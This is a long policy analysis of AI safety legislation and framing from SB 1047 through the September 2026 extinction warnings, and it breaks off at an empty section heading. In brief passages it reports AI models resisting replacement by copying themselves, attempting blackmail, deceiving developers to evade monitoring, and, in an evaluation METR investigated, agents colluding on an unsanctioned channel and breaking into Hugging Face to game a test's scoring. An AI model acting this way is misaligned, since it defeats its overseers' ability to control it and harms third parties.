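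The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. That was roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that the committee's staff wrote for legislators. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

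- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

In its opening findings, the legislature warns that AI "not properly subject to human controls" could help people create weapons of mass destruction. Neither the findings nor the definitions mention extinction.

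Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train such a model.

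### Who talked about extinction

The legislature's own staff talked about extinction most openly. Their June 2024 analysis began with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that loss of control could end in human extinction. The staff repeated the phrase to explain the bill's purpose, and quoted the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The bill still passed both houses in late August.

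The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups, but it wrote about citizens' safety, national security and help for startups in the letter that the analysis quotes. Encode Justice, another sponsor, also emphasised national security.

Wiener went further and disowned the extinction argument. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" frightened by "science fiction". He replied that the bill was about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that could shut down the power grid or the banks, not about risks like those in the *Terminator* films, whatever people thought of them. He called the harms the bill covered catastrophic "though not necessarily existential".

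He was answering Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. A group of members of Congress later made a similar complaint to Newsom, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

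Wiener cited the risk of bioweapons to support SB 1047, but opponents dismissed that risk as speculative, just as they dismissed existential risk. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which the technology trade group sent with other opponents, called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and gave mass-casualty weapons as the example. The letter then cited research that language models pose no existential threat, although Wiener had said the bill was not about existential threats.

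Bills on everyday harms fared better that year. Wiener listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and discrimination. Newsom later said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. But requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI costs the developer of a large model far less than SB 1047 would have, so the difference in cost could explain the result just as well as the difference in framing. Wiener also noted that some companies opposing SB 1047 opposed some or all of the other bills.

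### Liability, cost and the veto

Opponents also raised economic objections. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to harsh penalties, high compliance costs and liability for developers who failed to foresee how others might misuse their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill would reduce investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Lofgren worried that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for how others used them. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off.

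The bill's defenders thought opponents exaggerated the burden. Four academics, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a licence (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Legislators had also softened the bill over the summer. For example, the June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required developers to take "reasonable care".

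In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned neither extinction nor liability. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost, so small models that might be just as dangerous would escape regulation, while large ones would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

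That phrase gives some support to the theory that extinction talk hurt the bill. Newsom's references to "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks" resemble critics' argument that the dangers the bill addressed were hypothetical. Lofgren praised the veto in similar terms, saying that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for a different reason, saying that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber 2024).

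### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow many of their recommendations. The table draws on the final text of SB 1047 and on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which also describes the penalties in both bills.

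| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **Loss of control** | A model that commits what would be a crime, with limited oversight | The same with no meaningful oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control |
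| **Release of a dangerous model** | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| **Ability to shut models down** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| **Highest penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

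If a company spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

The duties shrank, but the language about AI escaping control became more explicit. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

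Opponents also argued differently. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked for changes to the rules on trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines. In the long extract that the committee's staff quoted, they complained that SB 53 left out small developers and so ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and they never called the dangers fictional. Their reasons may have been tactical, since a bill that covers small companies is harder to pass, but in 2025 they evidently found it more useful to accept the danger than to mock it.

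Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said leading developers already did most of what the bill required.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he argued that it would protect the public while letting the industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The announcement also cited the experts' report and Congress's failure to act. Government Technology reported that his signing message mentioned public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Wiener spoke of "commonsense guardrails". Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, celebrated wider access to computing power, because the law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster (*Victory!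 Governor Signs SB 53*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

### Did extinction talk sink SB 1047, or was there too little of it?

Nate Soares had urged the people drafting SB 1047 to say much more plainly that AI threatens humanity with extinction, and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls that a friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought the warning about extinction had not got through. He pointed to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would help China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Neither man seemed to think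 the issue was human survival. Soares concedes that he and his friend both took the veto as support for what they already believed.

SB 53 became law a few months after Soares published that account, and it provides a partial test. If talk of extinction caused SB 1047 to fail, the successful bill should have avoided the subject. In one respect it did, since the Center for AI Safety's political arm was no longer a sponsor. But the committee's analysis listed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory as supporters, and the staff again cited the 2023 extinction statement.

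The bargaining over SB 53 is better evidence because it shows what opponents asked for. According to the committee's staff, legislators dropped independent audits to satisfy opponents, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the strictest duties to companies with revenues above $500 million rather than $100 million. They also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. But they kept the clauses on models that evade control or deceive their developers. Legislators would probably have dropped those clauses first if the main obstacle had been fear of sounding like science fiction.

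Soares's explanation also has problems. Lofgren did understand SB 1047 as a bill about existential risk, and that was one of her reasons for opposing it. Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, and neither could vote on the bill. Soares's complaint about mild requests also only partly applies to SB 1047. He says that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", but the final text still included audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the bill more accurately in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, where he wrote that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it, but acknowledged that it did more than that.

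Some of what happened fits Soares's account. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI companies, and Soares thinks some politicians suspected something similar. Because Wiener denied that the bill was about existential risk, the California case doesn't show what would happen if a sponsor championed that argument. Soares's friend also admitted being unsure whether a bolder SB 1047 would have done worse.

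Cost and liability explain more of the difference between the two bills than either theory about extinction does. Opponents objected to the costs and liability in 2024 and negotiated over them in 2025, and the bill Newsom signed imposed much less of both. His stated reasons for the veto explain less. He had objected to rules that applied only to the largest models, but SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenues, although his own experts had advised against thresholds based on company size.

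Several other things changed between the bills. Newsom had commissioned the report that SB 53 was based on, so signing the bill let him follow through on his own initiative. A leading AI company supported the bill. The evidence had also grown, and the committee's staff could now cite one experiment in which a model threatened with replacement copied itself over its successor and another in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer. Two bills are too few to say how much each change mattered. Extinction talk may still have contributed to the veto by giving opponents a respectable reason to resist costs they already disliked.

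### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, argued for it mainly by citing bioweapons and crimes that an AI system might commit by itself. The bill covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage.

As passed, it required safety frameworks and gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

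Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Hochul said that New York and California were creating a common standard while the federal government lagged behind.

Opponents focused on the economy here too. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by AI investors and executives, made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress and argued that his bill would hold back American jobs and innovation. As in California, the governor accepted a law about catastrophes once it placed a lighter burden on the companies.

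### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, so its order of 2 June 2026 surprised many people. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that the order asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. It also asks companies to help choose "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Several departments must set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry can work with organisations such as power companies and hospitals to find and fix software weaknesses. Participation is voluntary.

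The immediate trigger for the order was Anthropic's Mythos model rather than an argument. Anthropic had said that Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking, was too dangerous to release to the public. According to Cameron, the model helped inspire an earlier version of the order that Trump dropped at the last minute.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that three senior officials revived it: Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Susie Wiles, who runs the White House staff. Trump's adviser David Sacks had led the attempts to stop it. Bessent and Cairncross had obvious reasons to care about hacking, since Bessent is responsible for the financial system and Cairncross for national cybersecurity policy, while no comparable official is responsible for preventing human extinction.

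The government may have wanted early access for more than defence. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had used the model internally for about a month before the government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, a policy expert quoted by Transformer. An official could want earlier access for intelligence and military advantage, without holding any view about superintelligence.

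The public case for the order did not rest on extinction warnings. In the week Trump signed it, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, because AI might soon improve itself with little human help. Officials had already drafted the order by then, so this appeal cannot have prompted it. The warnings of September 2026 came three months too late to influence it.

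People who fear extinction could still welcome the order. Dean Ball, who criticized it, called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" within the administration and expected it to lead to licensing. Testers who get a model early to see whether it can hack a bank could also check whether it tries to escape their control. Some officials may have had that use in mind without saying so.

The case suggests that even a reluctant government can act quickly when a capability is visible and an agency has a reason to care about it. But an argument about hacking persuaded this administration only to ask companies for access, not to require it, and the measure was weaker than SB 53, which at least includes fines.

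### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute but kept much of the work. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change therefore played down some everyday harms as well as the language of existential risk. But in July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

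The European Union put loss of control in the document itself. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must assess four "systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

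So European officials could put a danger that Wiener's critics had called science fiction on the same list as hacking and weapons. Meta refused to sign the code, but the reasons it gave were legal uncertainty and requirements that went beyond the Act.

In China, the most direct discussion of human survival has come from outside the legislative process. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that runaway improvement in AI could endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

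The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering every stage of a system's life, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Officials must have been working on these plans for some time before the agency announced them on 3 November, so the essay is unlikely to have caused them. It may instead express a worry that officials already shared. Nobody can tell whether that worry will lead to duties for developers until China publishes a draft law.

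### Why the wording of a law is weak evidence of what persuaded people

Preventing human extinction is not the stated purpose of any American measure described here. Lawyers would probably have written similar definitions whichever argument had prevailed, so the wording does not show whether the extinction argument or arguments about weapons and hacking persuaded the legislators. A court cannot enforce a law after human extinction, so a law meant to prevent it has to regulate something smaller and earlier, such as a model that evades control or an accident that kills 50 people.

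A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the omission reveals. Suppose that a legislator moved by fear of extinction would leave the word out of her bill 90% of the time, because it is hard to define and attracts ridicule. A legislator moved by fear of hacking would leave it out 95% of the time. Before reading the bill, an observer thinks that either motive is equally likely. If the word is missing, the probability that the motive was hacking becomes

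0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The observer has learned almost nothing.

Politicians may also not give their real reasons in public, because they choose reasons that suit their audience. Newsom complained about thresholds based on size but then signed a law that had them. A sponsor who privately fears extinction may talk about power grids to win more votes, as Wiener's critics suspected SB 1047's supporters of doing.

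Legislators can also vote for the same law for different reasons. The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. The bill's eventual supporters included trade unions, parents' groups, Anthropic and organisations founded to prevent human extinction. A clause on incident reports could appeal to all of them, and each argument for the bill may have persuaded only a few.

Adopted measures also give an incomplete record of how extinction warnings affected policy. If a warning frightened a cautious legislator away from sponsoring a bill, researchers would have no bill to examine. If a warning persuaded a governor to begin a study that led to a modest law two years later, the study might be the only influence named in the law.

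Better evidence would come from what people said before they knew the outcome. Researchers could interview legislators and their staff confidentially, compare successive drafts of a bill with the letters that arrived between them, and ask which meetings changed a vote. For SB 1047, the most useful evidence would be the private advice Newsom received in September 2024. If his advisers wrote mostly about companies leaving the state, cost was probably decisive. If they wrote that the bill would make him look like a believer in science fiction, that would support the drafters who wanted to avoid the subject of extinction.

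## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and what followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Members of Congress were already working on four moderate bills. Because the warning has an exact date, we can compare what the bills' sponsors had planned before it with what happened afterwards.

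### Four bills already under way

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published in early June. According to Transformer, the draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and had the Center license outside auditors. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

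The draft had serious political problems three months before Coxon's post. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections on 3 November, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

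On 25 June the House science committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to give the Center a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turned one part of their draft into a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

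In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar said on 30 July that they would advance it "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (2026). Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate votes on.

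The other two bills were narrower. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks including loss of control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

Lawmakers also had a recent incident to consider. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The incident showed a large number of agents cooperating to do something their developer had not authorised,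 though it did not show that AI could kill everyone.

### The warnings and the first replies

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within a few years. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

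Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel that would study AI across committee boundaries. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

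One senior Democrat, the party's top member on a House or Senate committee, reacted differently. The lawmaker told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Moderates have long feared this reaction, and here it came from a member of the party more inclined to regulate.

The same lawmaker still thought Congress needed a better understanding of AI, and supported a select committee because it would save other committees' staff the work of learning the subject. The warning hurt Coxon's credibility with this lawmaker, but there is no sign that it lost audits or incident reporting a vote. We also can't tell from one anonymous interview how many colleagues felt the same way. Members who privately thought the warnings absurd had little reason to say so to a reporter during a week of public alarm.

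President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns. By 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

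That last claim has some basis. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. But a power that officials use case by case does not require companies to publish risk reports or admit auditors, so it does only part of what the moderate bills would do.

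House Speaker Mike Johnson was less scornful than Trump but reached a similar conclusion. On 15 September he said that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, but he argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House.

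### The proposed ban

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the proposed ban on superintelligence that they had promised soon after Coxon's post. Besides the ban and the pause on advanced AI, their bill would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing a model and to get the department's approval before releasing one. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read broadly, the clause on deception could cover models already on sale, because researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests.

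Besides extinction, Sanders mentioned threats to democracy and the financial system, and he compared the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and praised medical breakthroughs. Even the sponsors of a radical demand evidently thought that colleagues might respond better to warnings of a smaller catastrophe and a promise to keep the useful parts of AI.

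### The order and the accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with AI companies. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and communications. The order placed no safety duties on companies. A week earlier, Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

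The new vocabulary could make the debate harder to follow. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would surpass humans, while the government now uses almost the same word for a chatbot that answers questions about taxes. A voter who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence might reasonably think he wants to ban all AI.

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dealt with safety more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It lists four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies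 promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

An audit of whether a model works as intended is narrower than an audit of whether it is safe. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for growing a virus may be working as intended, because its designers trained it to answer questions well. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have a wider task, because the bill covers catastrophic risk from misuse as well as from loss of control. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, whereas the accord carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

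### What became of the moderate bills

The table shows where each bill stood before Coxon's post and the main developments after it. The information on December comes from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison of bills then before Congress.

| Bill | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Obernolte–Trahan** | Introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party | OpenAI endorsed its audits on 15 September. By early December Trahan had revised it to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version |
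| **Thune–Klobuchar** | Klobuchar had promised action right after the August recess | Senators disagreed over its scope, and talks had stalled by 29 September |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal** | Already drafted | The sponsors pressed for a vote. The bill lacked enough support for floor action in mid-September |
| **Lieu–Moran** | Already drafted | Lieu campaigned for it while Moran urged caution. It too lacked enough support for floor action in mid-September |

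The Senate negotiations changed the most from week to week. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators were at odds over how far the bill should go.

By 14 September the negotiators were debating a "duty of care". Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The next day Thune said he would see whether the bill got "any traction". Two weeks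 later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

The warnings may have hurt this bill by making it more ambitious. Aides told Roll Call that it built on an innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. The new bill's power to block models goes well beyond accountability. If senators added that power because of the public alarm, the alarm could have made the bill unacceptable to some Republicans. But they may have added it during the summer in response to the break-ins, and no public draft shows which explanation is right.

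Preemption was a problem for every version. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard and was not part of the Thune–Klobuchar negotiations. She later unveiled her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act dealt with the same objection but left her without Obernolte's formal support. Many Democrats and safety groups disliked preemption, but some Republicans and companies wanted a federal bill mainly because it would set a single national rule. Neither side's position depends on whether AI might cause human extinction.

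### More attention, but little of it from leaders

Individual lawmakers clearly paid more attention to AI risk after the warnings. Before then, few outside a small group of specialists had asked for emergency sessions or new committees. Investors also reacted. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development.

The people who control the agenda responded much less. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that any AI bill would get a vote and pointed to other priorities. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

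House leaders did make time for a different complaint about AI, the effect of data centres on energy costs. On 16 September the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. Voters' anger about electricity bills worried Republicans before the midterms, and the vote fits the argument that legislators act on harms their constituents already feel.

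It is weaker evidence about framing than it looks, though. The bill only required regulators to consider a standard, so it was much easier to support than mandatory audits of the country's most valuable companies. Johnson had also chosen the bill for the floor by 11 September, and his staff must have begun work on it earlier. A fairer comparison would use a bill that was justified by extinction risk and placed an equally small burden on companies.

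Alfour's claim that most policymakers have not heard about extinction risk also looks incomplete after September. By the middle of the month, members of Congress would have found it hard to avoid the subject. Many asked for action, but the leaders had heard the argument and rejected it.

### Did the ban make moderates look reasonable?

One safety group used the ban as the contrast effect would predict. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach." His group had opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June, so he was placing it between a bill he disliked and a ban he would not endorse. He also distanced the group from the ban, and in the Austrian experiment on climate groups, moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals.

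Trahan did less to distance herself. On 15 September she spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a Washington event that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, and said her bill should "just be the start". That remark may reassure supporters who think audits are too weak, but it also gives opponents a reason to treat audits as the first step towards a ban, which is how an association effect would begin.

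Johnson's remarks that day came close to such an effect. Asked about the warnings, he argued against a moratorium, although none of the four moderate bills contained one. A listener who knew nothing else would have thought the choice was between stopping AI and letting companies police themselves. A week later at the United Nations, Trump similarly attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Both men had opposed regulation before September, so the talk of bans and pauses probably gave them a convenient target rather than changing their minds.

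There is some evidence that what counts as moderate has changed. In July, Charlie Bullock found the FRONTIER Act surprisingly serious. By early December, it was the mildest of the three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared. If the proposed ban made the two stricter bills easier to imagine, it helped the cause of regulation in a way that no poll or vote had yet recorded. But the break-ins could have had the same effect, and stricter bills are not necessarily closer to passing.

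None of these events shows that a moderate bill gained a sponsor because the ban was also proposed. To show that, a researcher would need to find a lawmaker who refused to support audits before 23 September and agreed to afterwards, preferably one who explained the change.

### Republicans against Republicans

Replies in the first week split partly along party lines. Most members who called for urgent action were Democrats, while the president and the speaker led the opposition. Loss of control may be a less partisan subject only until prominent politicians take sides.

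But Republicans disagreed among themselves. Luna wanted a special session. Hawley said the administration was already doing some informal testing and he wanted to make sure it continued. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but thought companies should write the first rules and Congress could turn some of them into law. Moran, who had cosponsored the kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. Thune was still negotiating with Klobuchar after Trump's posts.

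These positions differ more over the remedy than over the danger. Tillis and Cantwell both wanted enforceable rules, but he would have let the industry design them, while she wanted federal standards and independent testing. An advocate could convince both that AI might escape human control and still not get them to vote for the same bill.

The split among Republicans is especially important because they controlled both chambers of Congress. A Democrat who became more alarmed in September could make speeches and add her name to bills, but could not schedule a vote. Making a Republican leader less hostile would have helped the sponsors more than alarming another Democrat, but the warnings seem to have had the second effect much more often.

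Trump's hostility may also have depended heavily on who was speaking. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked for him. Republicans might have responded differently to the same warning from a general or a pastor. It is impossible to tell from the events of September, because the best-known messengers all came from Anthropic.

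### A concession or a substitute for law?

If a threat makes moderates easier to deal with, companies should concede more as a ban looks more likely. The accord can look like such a concession because six fierce competitors agreed to outside evaluators six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their proposal.

The order of events counts against that reading. Johnson announced the White House meeting eight days before the unveiling, and a ban had almost no chance of passing a Congress under his party's control. OpenAI had also proposed mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models in June, as long as officials could not block their release, according to Transformer. In mid-September it endorsed independent audits that the FRONTIER Act would make compulsory, so a promise two weeks later to accept audits voluntarily was no new concession for OpenAI.

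The accord fits Johnson's preference for self-regulation much better. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, suggesting that little more was needed. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The document mentions future laws or regulations, though vaguely. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members. The board would be a stronger measure than the accord if it had legal powers.

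The administration and the companies also had a financial reason to prefer a voluntary arrangement. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times. These donations don't prove that Trump designed the accord to please donors, since he had opposed most AI regulation anyway.

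The accord does harm as a substitute only if it replaces something better. Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled on the morning of 29 September, hours before the companies signed. So the accord did not stop the talks, although senators had known for two weeks that the White House was planning a meeting and may have been waiting for it. The accord could do more damage later if members who would otherwise have supported a law tell voters that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

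The accord could also help, because companies that had already set up audit teams and independent boards would find a later audit law cheaper to obey and might oppose it less. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 followed that pattern. The accord's effect depends on whether the auditors get real access and publish what they find.

### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

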